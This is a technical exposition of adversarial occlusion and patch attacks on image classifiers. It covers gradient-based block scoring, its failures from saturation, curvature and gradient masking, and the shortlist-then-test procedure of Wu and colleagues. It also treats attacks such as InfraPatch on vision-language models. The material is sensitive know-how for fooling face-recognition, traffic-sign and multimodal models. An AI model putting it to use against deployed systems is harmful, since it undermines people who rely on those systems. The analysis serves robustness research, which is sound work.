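When the model is already almost certain of the true class, the gradient of the loss nearly vanishes. With only one rival class k, it equals (1 − p_y)(∇zₖ − ∇z_y). Suppose p_y is 0.99 and changing a block raises the rival's logit by 10 relative to the true class's. The first-order estimate of the loss change is 0.1, but the actual change is about 5.4. This saturation doesn't affect the ranking here, because the factor 1 − p_y is the same for every block. But if p_y is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, all the scores tie. The attacker can avoid this by differentiating the gap between the logits instead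 of the loss.

Figures from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues are consistent with saturation, although they don't use the term. On 10,000 photographs, a ten-step PGD attack against a standard ResNet-50 failed on only about 25 images (0.25%). The sum of absolute gradient values averaged 0.030 on those images and 3,021 on the rest. AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, reduced the model's accuracy to 0%, so the images with tiny gradients weren't robust.

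With more than two classes, the softmax can also make the first-order estimate rank blocks in the wrong order. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a dog probabilities of 0.9 for dog, 0.0999 for wolf and 0.0001 for toaster. Perturbing a block over the ears would raise only the wolf logit, by 2, and perturbing a block in the corner would raise only the toaster logit, by 12.

| Block | First-order estimate | Actual loss change |
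|---|---|---|
| Ears: wolf logit rises by 2 | 0.200 | 0.49 |
| Corner: toaster logit rises by 12 | 0.001 | 2.85 |

The gradient score for the ears is more than 160 times that for the corner, but the corner block raises the loss almost six times as much. The logits in this example are linear, so the error comes entirely from weighting the change in the toaster logit by toaster's probability before the attack. This weighting is least suitable for patches that raise the probability of a class unrelated to the scene, like the toaster sticker of Brown and colleagues.

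Even a small perturbation can succeed by targeting a class the model ranks as unlikely. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) show two photographs on which AutoAttack failed after trying only the nine classes with the highest logits. The attack succeeded when they targeted the class ranked 18th on one photograph and 52nd on the other. They chose these targets by dividing each class's logit gap by the size of that gap's gradient, which estimates how far the image must move to close the gap. A block attacker could estimate each logit separately and then apply the softmax to the estimates. This would correct the estimate in the toaster example but would require a backward pass for each class.

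### When the ranking survives

An estimate can be badly wrong in size and still rank the blocks correctly. If every actual loss change were three times its estimate, the estimates would be poor forecasts but the attacker would lose nothing by choosing the highest. Writing S for a block's first-order estimate and R for its remainder, A really is better than B when

S_A − S_B > R_B − R_A.

In the reversal example, A's estimate is higher by 10 − 4 = 6, but B's remainder is higher by 3 − (−12) = 15, so the estimates rank A and B in the wrong order. If both remainders had been −12, both estimates would have been far too high, but A would still have been the right choice.

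Some ranking errors matter little, such as swapping two neighbouring rectangles that overlap almost entirely. The serious error is giving a good block a very low score, as with the one over both eyes. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores also favours blocks whose scores are too high.

Most published measurements of linearity report only the size of the error.

### Measured departures from linearity

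Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the worst error of the first-order estimate within a given limit on the change. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, they set the limit at 8/255 per value and searched for the worst case with 50 steps of PGD. The error in the loss was of the order of 10 for networks trained against attacks of only one or two steps, and of the order of 0.1 for networks trained against attacks of four or more. An error of 10 is very large, since a loss of 10 means that the true class has a probability of about 0.00005.

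Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-18 with the same network after further training on attacked images. The further training greatly reduced the curvature of the loss, averaged over 100 test images. When they attacked the standard network with changes limited to 4/255, a single gradient step reduced its accuracy to 38.0%, while 20 steps of PGD reduced it to 0.2%. After the further training, the same attacks left accuracies of 61.0% and 56.9%. So on the standard network, an attack that kept recomputing the gradient was much more effective than one that computed it once, even for changes this small.

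Curvature does not always change the order of the blocks. If the loss curved in only one direction, and that direction coincided with the gradient, the quadratic term would be a constant times S². The loss change would then be S + cS², which rises with S whenever S and c are positive, so blocks with positive scores would keep their order. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the loss curved strongly in only a few directions. They also measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature, where 1 means perfect alignment. It averaged 0.43 before the further training and 0.90 after it. The standard network is therefore quite far from the case that preserves the order, and the more robust one is fairly near it, at least close to the image.

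Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, estimated the logit of the predicted class from its gradient and divided the error by the logit's actual value. He also compared the direction of a single gradient-sign step with that of a ten-step PGD attack. These are some of his results on CIFAR-10:

| Model | Linear error at 8/255 | Linear error at 16/255 | Cosine of one-step and PGD directions at 8/255 |
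|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 3.9 | 30.2 | 0.06 |
| Standard WideResNet-28 | 4.0 | 60.8 | 0.07 |
| Trained with PGD at 8/255 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| Trained with PGD at 16/255 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.79 |
| Trained with one-step attacks at 16/255 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 0.07 |

Doubling the limit multiplied the error by about 8 on one standard network and 15 on the other. A purely quadratic error would have quadrupled if the logits had stayed the same. The absolute figures are less certain, because Gomes labels them as percentages although they look like plain ratios, and because a few images whose logits end up near zero could dominate an average of relative errors. The contrast between standard and PGD-trained networks is too large for either problem to explain easily, and the cosines are consistent with it.

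### Gradient maps compared with covered pixels

Ancona and colleagues tested whether pixel attributions add up. For each input, they zeroed 100 random sets of n features, one set at a time, and recorded the change in the class score. They correlated these changes with the sums of the features' attributions, for n from one to about 80% of the input, and averaged the results over a thousand inputs for each dataset.

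One of the methods Ancona and colleagues study sets features to zero one at a time and uses the measured effects as scores. These scores are exact for single features, but in every experiment their correlation with the effect of removing a whole set fell steadily as the sets grew. So knowing exactly what each pixel does alone is not enough to predict what a group of pixels does. The correlation remained fairly high for medium-sized sets on simple models. On a shallow text classifier that behaved almost linearly, all the methods were nearly perfect at almost every set size. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they study, including gradient × input, are exact for sets of every size only if the model behaves linearly.

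This is the closest published test to the one a block attacker needs, but it differs in three ways. The features were scattered at random, whereas a block covers a connected region and may hide a whole eye or wheel, where interactions are probably stronger. The test used class scores instead of the loss, so it left out the weighting by probability that caused the toaster error. It also used ordinary correlation across random sets, which doesn't show whether the highest-scoring set was among the most damaging.

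A direct test would rank all the blocks in an image by gradient score and again by the loss change after covering each one, then report the rank correlation. A search found no published correlations of this kind, though some may exist. On Wu and colleagues' face grid, the test would need only 875 forward passes per image for each fill.

### Does near-linearity extend to large blocks?

There are good reasons to trust the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues explained small-change attacks by the linearity of networks, and later work supports a version of this. Bubeck and colleagues prove that random two-layer networks are nearly linear for changes much smaller than the image, meaning that the gradient hardly varies. Melamed and colleagues prove a similar result for trained two-layer networks when the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace and the change is at right angles to it. Their attack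 is also evidence that a linear ranking can be useful on a network that isn't linear. It chooses 9 target classes from 100 candidates using gradients taken once, at the original image. In their experiments it succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did, and on some others.

*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) measures the error of a linear approximation as an image moves away from its starting point, in random and adversarial directions. For adversarially trained networks, the approximation stayed good up to about the size of change used in training. In Gomes's results, the network trained with PGD at 8/255 was still fairly linear at 16/255.

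But a block attack changes the image much more than any of these experiments did. A change of half the range is 16 times as large as a change of 8/255. In Euclidean distance, the 100 × 50 block moves a face image about 5 times as far as an attack that changes every value by 8/255. For standard networks, Gomes found that doubling the limit multiplied the error many times over. For adversarially trained networks, the evidence extends only slightly beyond the training limit, and that training used small changes spread over the whole image.

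The theory does not cover large blocks either. Bubeck and colleagues consider images with d values whose length, the square root of the sum of squares, is √d. Near-linearity holds for changes much shorter than √d, but they say the landscape may be very complicated for changes of about that length. Changing every value in a tenth of an image by about its own size produces a change of length roughly 0.32√d. This fraction of √d is the same for any image size, so the change never becomes small in the sense the theorem requires. The perturbations that fool their random networks have a length of about 1, which is 1/388 of √d for a 224 × 224 colour image. A fixed limit of 8/255 per value doesn't meet the theorem's condition either, though it comes closer.

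The proof by Melamed and colleagues is also limited to changes at right angles to the directions in which natural images vary. A block that hides an eye or a wheel changes the image partly along those directions, so the proof does not cover it.

The argument from linearity therefore supports block scores for faint changes, such as a semi-transparent block with a limit of 8/255, especially on an adversarially trained model. For full-range blocks, it gives some reason to expect gradient scores to beat a random choice, because changing a region with steep gradients has a strong effect at least at first. It doesn't justify assuming that the top-scoring block is the best.

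### Masked gradients

On some models, the gradient is misleading even for tiny changes. With this problem, called gradient masking or gradient obfuscation, successful attacks exist but the gradient at the image doesn't lead to them. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient direction for several networks. The loss rose quickly and stayed high on an undefended network, but on networks with masked gradients it rose sharply close to the image and then fell very rapidly, much as it does for block A.

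This often happens by accident. Adversarial training with single-step attacks is fast, but the network may suddenly lose its resistance to multi-step attacks while still resisting the single-step attack it trains on. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, describe how the loss becomes highly non-linear when this happens, which makes single-step attacks ineffective. They could also cause the failure at perturbation limits where it didn't normally occur, by adding a simple class-dependent pattern to each training image.

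In Gomes's tests, a network trained with one-step attacks at 16/255 had 88.5% accuracy under a one-step attack of that size and 0% under PGD. The average length of its input gradient was about 90 times that of a network trained with PGD at the same limit. Block scores on this network would therefore be high, but they would hold only very close to the image. Masking also occurs in less crude defences, such as Adversarial Interpolation, a published method that kept 76% accuracy under a one-step attack at 8/255 but only 39% under AutoAttack.

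The attacker measures the loss change by pasting a grey square onto the image and running the model. This requires no gradient, so gradient masking can't distort the measurement, but it can still interfere afterwards, when the attacker optimises the pixels in the square with PGD, which does use gradients.

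## The procedure: shortlist by gradient, then test with the model

Testing a position with a grey square takes one forward pass. In their rectangular occlusion attack, Wu and colleagues use the gradient to reduce the number of positions they test this way. They score every position on a grid from a single backward pass, then run the model on the few with the highest scores. They optimise a fill at the position where this test raised the loss most.

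### The algorithm step by step

The attack starts from an image of N × N pixels, its true class, a rectangle of fixed size, a stride S and a shortlist length C.

1. Run the model forward and backward once on the unchanged image to get the input gradient of the loss.
2. Go through the grid of positions (jS, kS), where j and k are whole numbers. At each one, add up the squared gradients inside the rectangle whose top-left corner is there.
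3. Keep the C positions with the highest sums.
4. Paste a rectangle at each of these positions in turn, run the model forward and record the loss. Keep the position with the highest loss.
5. Hold the position fixed and run PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle.

The sum in step 2 is the squared-gradient score, which does not depend on the fill. Step 4 re-ranks the shortlist by loss, which gives the same order as ranking by actual loss change because the original loss is the same for every candidate. The rectangle in this step is only a probe. Wu and colleagues make it mid-grey (127.5 in every channel, on a scale from 0 to 255).

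The published pseudocode replaces the current best position when a candidate's loss is "higher than previous loss". This has to mean higher than the highest loss so far, because comparing each candidate only with the one before it could return the wrong position. The pseudocode also returns j and k, which the programmer has to multiply by S to get pixel coordinates.

For example, suppose the grid has only five positions.

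| Position | Gradient score | Loss change with a grey rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| a | 90 | 0.4 |
| b | 70 | 1.9 |
| c | 65 | 1.1 |
| d | 40 | 2.3 |
| e | 15 | 0.2 |

With C = 3, the attacker tests a, b and c and picks b. Choosing the highest gradient score would have given a, and testing all five would have given d. Raising C to 4 is enough to find d. With C = 1, the gradient score alone determines the choice, and with C = 5, the procedure is an exhaustive search.

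In step 5, Wu and colleagues use 7, 20, 30 or 50 PGD steps, with step sizes of 32, 16, 8 and 4 respectively. Each combination lets a pixel value move by at least 200 in total, so a pixel that starts at mid-grey can reach black or white. The position stays fixed during this stage, even if the resulting fill would do more harm somewhere else.

### Settings and grid sizes

Wu and colleagues ran the attack on face photographs and on small images of traffic signs, with two rectangle shapes for each.

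| | Faces | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Image size | 224 × 224 | 32 × 32 |
| Rectangles | 100 × 50 and 70 × 70 | 10 × 5 and 7 × 7 |
| Stride S | 5 | 2 |
| Positions in the pseudocode's grid | 44² = 1,936 | 16² = 256 |
| Positions where the rectangle fits | 875 and 961 | 168 and 169 |
| Shortlist length C | 30 | 10 |

The pseudocode lets j and k run up to N/S whatever the size of the rectangle, so many positions are too close to the right or bottom edge for the whole rectangle to fit. On a face, the last corner in the grid is at row 215 and column 215, where only a 9 × 9 piece of the rectangle would be inside the image. The 100 × 50 rectangle doesn't fit at 1,061 of the 1,936 positions, so an exhaustive search that didn't skip them would use more than half of its forward passes on partial rectangles. The shortlist version is less affected, because partial rectangles cover fewer pixels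 and seldom have a sum of squares high enough to reach the top 30.

The grid also leaves the bottom four rows and the rightmost four columns of the image uncovered, because the next position in either direction would put part of the 100 × 50 rectangle outside the image. Adding one more row and one more column of positions, flush with the bottom and right edges, would fix this.

### Counting the passes

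The number of passes for one image depends on how the attacker chooses the position. These totals include the final 30 PGD steps and cover only positions where the rectangle fits.

| Method | Faces, 100 × 50: forward / backward | Signs, 7 × 7: forward / backward |
|---|---|---|
| PGD at every grid position | 26,250 / 26,250 | 5,070 / 5,070 |
| Grey probe at every grid position, then PGD at the best | 905 / 30 | 199 / 30 |
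| Gradient shortlist, grey probe on C positions, then PGD at the best | 61 / 31 | 41 / 31 |
| Highest gradient score, then PGD there | 31 / 31 | 31 / 31 |

A backward pass takes roughly as much computation as one or two forward passes. On that basis, finding a position on a face by testing a grey probe everywhere takes about 27 times as much computation as using the shortlist. For the whole attack, including PGD, the ratio falls to about eight to ten on faces and about three on signs. Running PGD at every position on a face takes around 600 times as much computation as the shortlist attack.

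Replacing PGD with a grey probe at every location therefore saves much more computation than restricting the probe to a shortlist afterwards. The replacement is also riskier, because it uses a stand-in for the attack itself, while the shortlist only limits where the attacker applies the probe.

Li and Ji (2021), in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, timed both versions of the search on 470 faces, with 50 optimisation steps per face. PGD with no position search took 108 seconds, the shortlist attack 129 seconds and the exhaustive attack 249 seconds. If optimising inside the rectangle takes as long as ordinary PGD, the shortlist search took about 21 seconds and the exhaustive search about 141, so the shortlist was less than 7 times faster. Based on the number of passes for their 70 × 70 rectangle, it should have been about 30 times faster.

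The shortlist only halved the time of the whole attack on Li and Ji's hardware. They don't break the times down, but one possible reason is that no grey test depends on another, so an attacker can run many of them in one batch on a graphics processor, while each PGD step has to wait for the one before it. The shortlist version could also lose time if the program sums the gradients rectangle by rectangle.

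Based on the same timings of 0.23 seconds per position, running PGD at all 875 positions would take about three and a half minutes per face. Attacking all 3,178 of Wu and colleagues' training faces once would take about a week, compared with 28 minutes for the exhaustive grey search and 15 minutes for the shortlist.

### Exhaustive search as the reference

Exhaustive search with a grey probe is the natural standard for judging a shortlist, because both apply the same test. The shortlist's winner never has a higher loss under grey than the exhaustive winner, and the two losses are equal whenever the best grey position is among the C candidates. Adding candidates to a shortlist never lowers its winner's loss under grey. These guarantees don't hold for the loss after PGD, where the shortlist may do better than exhaustive search by luck.

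Attacks using the shortlist succeed slightly less often than attacks using exhaustive search. Li and Ji compared the two searches on faces, traffic signs and ImageNet photographs, in targeted and untargeted attacks, with blocks covering 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of the pixels. Exhaustive search had the higher success rate in 21 of the 24 comparisons and the same rate in the other three. The widest gap was 2.2 percentage points, or about ten of the 470 faces, for untargeted attacks with a 2% block, where the shortlist succeeded on 62.3% of faces and exhaustive search on 64.5%. The difference is probably real because all 21 gaps are in the same direction, although any one gap of this size could be chance and the comparisons aren't independent, since they share images.

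Wu and colleagues show example faces with the position each search chose, but they don't report how often the two searches agree. A useful measure of agreement would need to allow for near misses, because two rectangles 5 pixels apart are almost the same attack.

"Exhaustive" always refers to a particular grid and fill. Wu and colleagues use the word first for PGD at every position and then for the grey search. Kimhi and colleagues use it for a sweep with ready-made patches. Their plan covers ten patches at three sizes on 50,000 images, or about 15 billion placements that fit inside the frame. They report 110 million forward passes, about 130 times fewer, so either each pass handled a batch of images or the sweep covered less than 1% of the placements. Their stride of 2 gives 7,744 positions for one 50 × 50 patch on one image, compared with the 30 that a gradient shortlist would test.

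### Choosing the shortlist length and the stride

Wu and colleagues say only that C should be small relative to the number of pixels, and they report no comparison of different values. Their values of C are 3.4% of the possible positions in the face images and 5.9% of those in the sign images. Computation grows in proportion to C, but running time may grow more slowly because candidates can be tested in batches. If 64 images fit in one batch, testing 64 candidates may take little longer than testing 30.

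The length of the final optimisation also helps in deciding how long the shortlist should be. Fifty PGD steps require 50 forward and 50 backward passes, so 30 grey tests add between a fifth and a third to the attack's computation. An attacker who plans to run hundreds of steps can use a much longer shortlist. For a thousand steps, any shortlist is hard to justify, because the 875 grey tests of a full search would add less than half to the computation.

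The shortlist may also contain many rectangles from the same part of the image. Neighbouring rectangles share most of their pixels, so they have similar sums of squares and tend to enter the top C together. On the face grid, the 30 best positions could form a cluster of 6 × 5 neighbouring grid points. Even the two rectangles at opposite corners of this cluster would share 45% of their area, so the attacker would use all 30 forward passes to test one part of the face.

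A finer grid makes this worse if C stays the same. With a stride of 1, the same cluster spans only a few pixels, and its two most distant rectangles share 87% of their area. A summed-area table makes it quick to score every pixel position, but an attacker who does so has to spread the shortlist out deliberately.

Non-maximum suppression, a standard method in object detection, can keep heavily overlapping rectangles off the shortlist. The attacker takes the position with the highest score, deletes any remaining position whose rectangle overlaps the chosen one by more than a set amount, such as half, and repeats until the shortlist is full. This needs no extra passes through the model. The pseudocode of Wu and colleagues has no such step, so their candidates are separated only by the stride of 5.

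Spreading the candidates out also has a drawback, because the attacker may delete a neighbour that was the best rectangle in its region. A second round of tests can recover it. After the first round finds a winner on a grid with a stride of 5, the attacker tests every position within two pixels of it in each direction. This takes 24 more forward passes and exactly fills the gap between the grid points.

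In *PBCAT*, Li and colleagues skip the tests. They argue that choosing locations by repeated forward passes takes too long, especially in object detection, where each of several objects in an image needs its own location. With 20 people in a street scene and 30 candidate locations for each, testing every candidate separately would take 600 forward passes. Instead, they place a patch at random, divide it into parts, and keep the half of the parts with the highest average gradient norm. Each optimisation step needs only one forward and one backward pass. Without the tests, they can't catch errors in the gradient score, but this may be acceptable in training, where they repeat the choice many times.

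### What a grey probe measures

A grey rectangle removes whatever the model was using in that part of the image and adds little beyond a flat patch with sharp edges. An optimised fill also removes the original pixels, but it can add strong evidence for a wrong class. The grey probe therefore measures mainly the effect of removing pixels, while the final attack also uses the added evidence.

In the two face examples that Wu and colleagues describe, the attack covered the upper lip and the area around the eyes. They note that this also makes the faces harder for people to recognise. One would expect these positions from a test that favours hiding facial features. They may also be good positions for optimised noise, but the grey test can't show that.

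Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker tried three positions on a face and measured the loss change at several stages.

| Position | Grey rectangle | After a few PGD steps | After full PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the eyes | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| On the cheek | 0.3 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| On the background | 0.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |

The grey probe selects the eyes and a short optimisation run selects the cheek, but the full attack works best on the background. Hiding the background has no effect because the model wasn't using it. Noise added there can still grow into a pattern that the model classifies as another person, but this happens too slowly for the short run to detect.

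Re-ranking with grey can even reject a position that the gradient correctly favoured. A block of mid-grey pixels with steep gradients can top the shortlist and may well be the best place for noise, but in step 4 it ranks below any candidate where the grey rectangle raises the loss at all. The two stages measure different properties, and a position has to do well on both to be chosen.

Li and Ji make the general criticism that the best location for a grey pattern may not be the best for the optimised one. They don't test this separately, but their success rates are weak evidence for it. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet photographs with a 1% block, exhaustive grey search followed by optimisation succeeded on 94.8% of images, and LaVAN, the attack by Karmon and colleagues, succeeded on 89.2%. In targeted attacks, LaVAN did better, with 86.3% against 81.1% for the grey search, even though it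 doesn't search for the most harmful position in each image. This fits the criticism, because hiding the right pixels should help more when any wrong answer will do than when the attacker needs a particular one.

This is weak evidence, though, because the two attacks differ in more than their choice of position, and on faces the grey search also did better than LaVAN in targeted attacks.

A direct check would run full PGD at every position on a sample of images and compare the best positions with those the grey probe picks. That is too slow for training but feasible as a one-off experiment. At the speed Li and Ji measured, 100 faces would take about six hours. Neither they nor Wu and colleagues report such a comparison, so it is unknown how often the grey probe's pick is still the best position after PGD for this attack.

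### Tests between a grey square and a full attack

An attacker who distrusts the grey probe can use a test closer to the final fill. For a shortlist of 30 positions, the main options need the following numbers of passes. These counts exclude the last forward pass per position needed to measure the final loss of an optimised fill.

| Test at each position | Forward passes | Backward passes | What it measures |
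|---|---|---|---|
| One grey rectangle | 30 | 0 | The harm of hiding the pixels |
| Eight flat colours | 240 | 0 | The harm of the best of these colours |
| Ten PGD steps | 300 | 300 | How quickly noise becomes harmful |
| Fifty PGD steps | 1,500 | 1,500 | The harm of a nearly finished fill |

The eight colours, which include black and white, are those that can be the best flat fill in the first-order estimate. At least one of them will differ clearly from any patch of the image, so this test avoids the problem of putting a grey fill on a grey patch. Wu and colleagues do something similar when they attack face recognition with adversarial spectacle frames, whose position they already know. They try five colours, measure the loss for each and start the optimisation from the most harmful one.

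An attacker could also optimise a fill at one position and use it as the probe everywhere else. This should work badly on a convolutional network, because Karmon and colleagues' noise failed after a shift of one pixel. Vision transformers are a partial exception, because they divide an image into square tiles before processing it. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021), noise shifted sideways by 4 pixels still fooled two transformers about 5% and 13% of the time. Noise shifted by 16 pixels, the width of a tile, sits in the same position within a new tile, and it fooled them 34.5% and 54% of the time. On two convolutional networks, the rates stayed between 4.5% and 11.5% whatever the shift. A finished fill might therefore serve as a rough probe on a transformer if the attacker moves it by whole tiles, although its success rate also fell as the distance grew.

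Short PGD runs avoid this problem by making a new fill at every position, but a position where noise works slowly may look poor after ten steps and still be the best after fifty. Wu and colleagues use a step of 4 for their 50-step attack. At that size, ten steps can move a pixel by at most 40 on the scale from 0 to 255. A rectangle that starts at mid-grey is still mostly grey when the trial ends, so the result partly repeats the grey test. With their 7-step setting, where each step is 32, a pixel can go from grey to black or white in four steps. A short trial should therefore use larger steps than the final attack, although this makes the fill rougher.

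After the trial, the attacker can continue from the fill it produced, which saves steps, or start afresh. *PASA-KV* (2026) starts afresh. It runs 100 trial updates on each candidate, here a layer of the model instead of a position in the image, discards the trial pixels, and then runs 10,000 updates from the original starting patch.

An attacker could also combine the tests by trying grey at the 30 shortlisted positions, running ten PGD steps at each of the best five, and then running 40 more at the best of those five. Including the initial gradient computation, this takes 121 forward and 91 backward passes, or roughly 1.6 times the computation of a single grey round followed by 50 steps. Choosing the five positions by grey alone would still discard those where only noise works. Taking three from the top of the grey ranking and two from the top of the gradient ranking could keep some of them.

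### InfraQR: a grey probe at the edges

The two attacks on infrared images, *InfraQR* and *InfraPatch*, use a grey probe and short trials. In *InfraQR*, Li and colleagues try the grey square at 16 positions along the edges of the image. The square is 37 pixels wide and covers less than 3% of the 224 × 224 image. The five positions along each edge are about 47 pixels apart, so neighbouring candidates don't overlap. Unlike a gradient shortlist from a fine grid, these tests each cover a new part of the image, but they leave most of it untested.

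Li and colleagues search only the edges of the image because they want to find out whether a patch can mislead the model without covering the main object. A grey square at the edge will usually hide little that matters, yet the optimised patterns still cut CLIP's accuracy to under 1%. A position can evidently be very vulnerable to an optimised pattern even when a patch there hides little of the object. They don't report how much harm the grey squares did on their own, so it is unclear how much more the optimised patterns did.

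The grey test in *InfraQR* also differs slightly from the attack's final goal. It measures only the similarity between the image and the true class, while the optimisation that follows is meant to push this similarity below that of the strongest rival class. A grey square that lowers the similarity to every class by the same amount scores well on the test but brings the model no closer to an error. Measuring the gap between the true class and its strongest rival would correct this without extra passes, since the model already compares the image with every class.

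The search is a tiny part of the computation when the optimisation runs to its limit. It takes 20 forward passes, counting the repeated corners, while the optimisation may take up to 1,000 updates, each with a forward and a backward pass. Li and colleagues could have tested many more positions with little extra computation. The search is a larger share of the total on easy images, because they stop optimising as soon as the prediction is wrong.

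### InfraPatch: short trials at random positions

The attack in *InfraPatch* makes the model report a giraffe that isn't there. It draws five random positions independently, so the same one can come up twice. If a trial produces the giraffe after ten updates, the attack skips the remaining positions. Otherwise it continues from the trial that reached the lowest loss at any point. The loss here measures distance from the attacker's goal.

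Each of these trials starts with the image's own pixels, converted to shades of grey, so the patch hides almost nothing at first. The optimiser, Adam, has a learning rate of 0.03 and usually changes a value by no more than about that much per update, so after ten updates most values have changed by at most about 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1. The trial therefore measures how fast a moderate change leads towards the target, whereas the grey square in *InfraQR* measures the effect of wiping the pixels out.

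There is good reason to prefer the trial for a targeted attack. In *InfraPatch*'s control experiments, unoptimised grey patches never produced the giraffe on any of the three models tested, either at a random position or in the centre. Covering part of a picture adds nothing that resembles a giraffe. A grey probe might still rank positions by small changes in the giraffe's probability, but those changes would be a side effect of covering part of the picture.

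The control experiments also compare the full attack with optimisation at a single random position.

| Model | One random position | Up to five trials, then continue |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (classification) | 88.48% | 95.15% |
| BLIP-2 (captions) | 75.67% | 86.00% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (yes-or-no questions) | 99.88% | 100% |

The trials raised the success rate by 6.67 percentage points on CLIP and 10.33 on BLIP-2, while LLaVA-1.5 left almost no room for improvement. The gains are several times larger than the variation between the three random seeds of the single-position runs. However, they don't come from the choice of position alone, because the full attack is allowed 340 updates, compared with 300 for the single-position attack, and has five chances to succeed early. A fairer comparison would give both attacks the same number of updates and include a version that runs all five trials and then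 continues from one at random, to show whether ten updates are enough to identify a good position.

*InfraQR* takes its candidates from a fixed list, and *InfraPatch* draws them at random. Neither uses a gradient score to choose them, although both attackers can compute gradients and use them to optimise the patch. For *InfraPatch*, the score would take almost no extra computation. If the image is already in shades of grey, the starting patch leaves it unchanged, so the first update computes the same input gradient at every position, apart from a small term that keeps the patch smooth. The attacker could use that one gradient to score every position before choosing five of them.

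## Why testing a shortlist beats taking the top gradient score

An attacker who has scored every block could skip the tests and run PGD at once on the block with the highest score. That is the same as using a shortlist of C = 1. A longer shortlist S still contains this top-scored block, b₁, so the best block on it must do at least as well in the test:

max over b in S of L(b) ≥ L(b₁),

where L(b) is the loss with the test fill pasted into block b. The argument assumes nothing about the quality of the gradient scores. If b₁ really is the best candidate, the tests confirm it, and if another candidate is better, the attacker switches.

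### Limits of the guarantee

The inequality applies only to the loss the attacker measured. If the probe is a grey square, the winning block does at least as much damage as b₁ when each is filled with grey, but an optimised fill may still do more damage at b₁. An attacker who wants the same guarantee for the final loss can run PGD at both blocks and keep the better result. With 30 steps, this adds 30 forward and 30 backward passes, but only on images where the tests pick a block other than b₁.

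The inequality also leaves out the computation that the tests use. Thirty forward passes take about as much computation as 10 to 15 PGD steps, so a fair comparison would give the attacker who skips the tests 40 to 45 steps instead of 30. For the 7-step attack that Wu and colleagues also use, the tests take more computation than the optimisation. Skipping them would allow two to three times as many steps, which might help more than a better position.

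### The optimizer's curse

The less the attacker can trust the top score, the more testing helps. The highest of many estimates tends to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, show that this happens even when every estimate is right on average. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

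The optimizer's curse weakens as the options differ more in value. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of their figures, if each option is worth one standard deviation more than the next, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time, but still overstates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average. With a gap of three standard deviations, the choice is right 98% of the time and the average overstatement is only 0.07. Neighbouring blocks in an image have very similar effects, so an attacker choosing between blocks is usually closer to the one-standard-deviation case.

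If the errors are equally large for every block, the top-scored block is still the best choice for an attacker who can't run any tests, even though its estimate is inflated. Inflation leads to bad choices when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose the true effects of 1,000 blocks have a standard deviation of 1, and the estimates have errors of standard deviation 1 for half the blocks and 3 for the other half. The highest estimate in the accurate half averages about 4.3, and that block's true effect averages 2.1. In the noisy half, the highest estimate averages about 9.6, but the block's true effect averages only about 1.0. An attacker who takes the top score will nearly always pick a block from the noisy half.

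Gradient scores probably differ in reliability within one image, since the loss departs further from the linear prediction for blocks where many units switch on or off. Running the model removes this problem for the fill being tested, because the measured loss has no error. The problem returns if the attacker uses the loss under grey to predict the loss after PGD.

### A model with 1,000 candidates

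A simple statistical model puts numbers on the gain. Suppose an image has 1,000 independent candidate blocks. Each has a gradient score X and a true effect Y, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Both follow the normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.5. The effect then splits into a part that the score predicts and a part that it misses:

Y = 0.5X + 0.87Z,

where Z is a standard normal value independent of X, and 0.87 is √(1 − 0.5²).

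The first quantity to find is the expected highest of n standard normal values. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the exact formula for any rank, which for the highest value becomes

n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx,

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the area under it to the left of x. For n = 1,000 the answer is 3.24. The top-scored block therefore has an expected score of 3.24 and an expected true effect of 0.5 × 3.24 = 1.62. An attacker who tested all 1,000 blocks would find one with an effect of 3.24 on average, twice as much.

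For a shortlist of 30, the calculation has three steps.

1. The 30 highest scores among 1,000 average about 2.26, so the true effects of these blocks average 0.5 × 2.26 = 1.13.
2. Around that average, the effects vary with a standard deviation of about 0.88. Almost all of this comes from Z, because the 30 scores are close together.
3. The expected highest of 30 standard normal values is 2.04, according to the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The best of the 30 therefore has an expected effect of about 1.13 + 0.88 × 2.04, or 2.9.

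The average block on the shortlist is worse than the top-scored one by 1.62 − 1.13 = 0.49. But testing lets the attacker choose the block with the most favorable Z, a gain of 1.8. The third step treats the 30 effects as normal, which is very nearly true here. Nagaraja and David (1994), in *Distribution of the Maximum of Concomitants of Selected Order Statistics*, derive the distribution of this maximum without that approximation.

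The same steps give the expected effect for other correlations and shortlist lengths.

| Correlation | C = 1 | C = 10 | C = 30 | C = 100 | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The first few tests matter most. At a correlation of 0.5, ten tests close about two-thirds of the gap between taking the top score and searching exhaustively, and 30 tests close about four-fifths. Going from 30 to 100 tests adds less than 0.2. At a correlation of 0.9, testing improves little on taking the top score, and ten tests are plenty.

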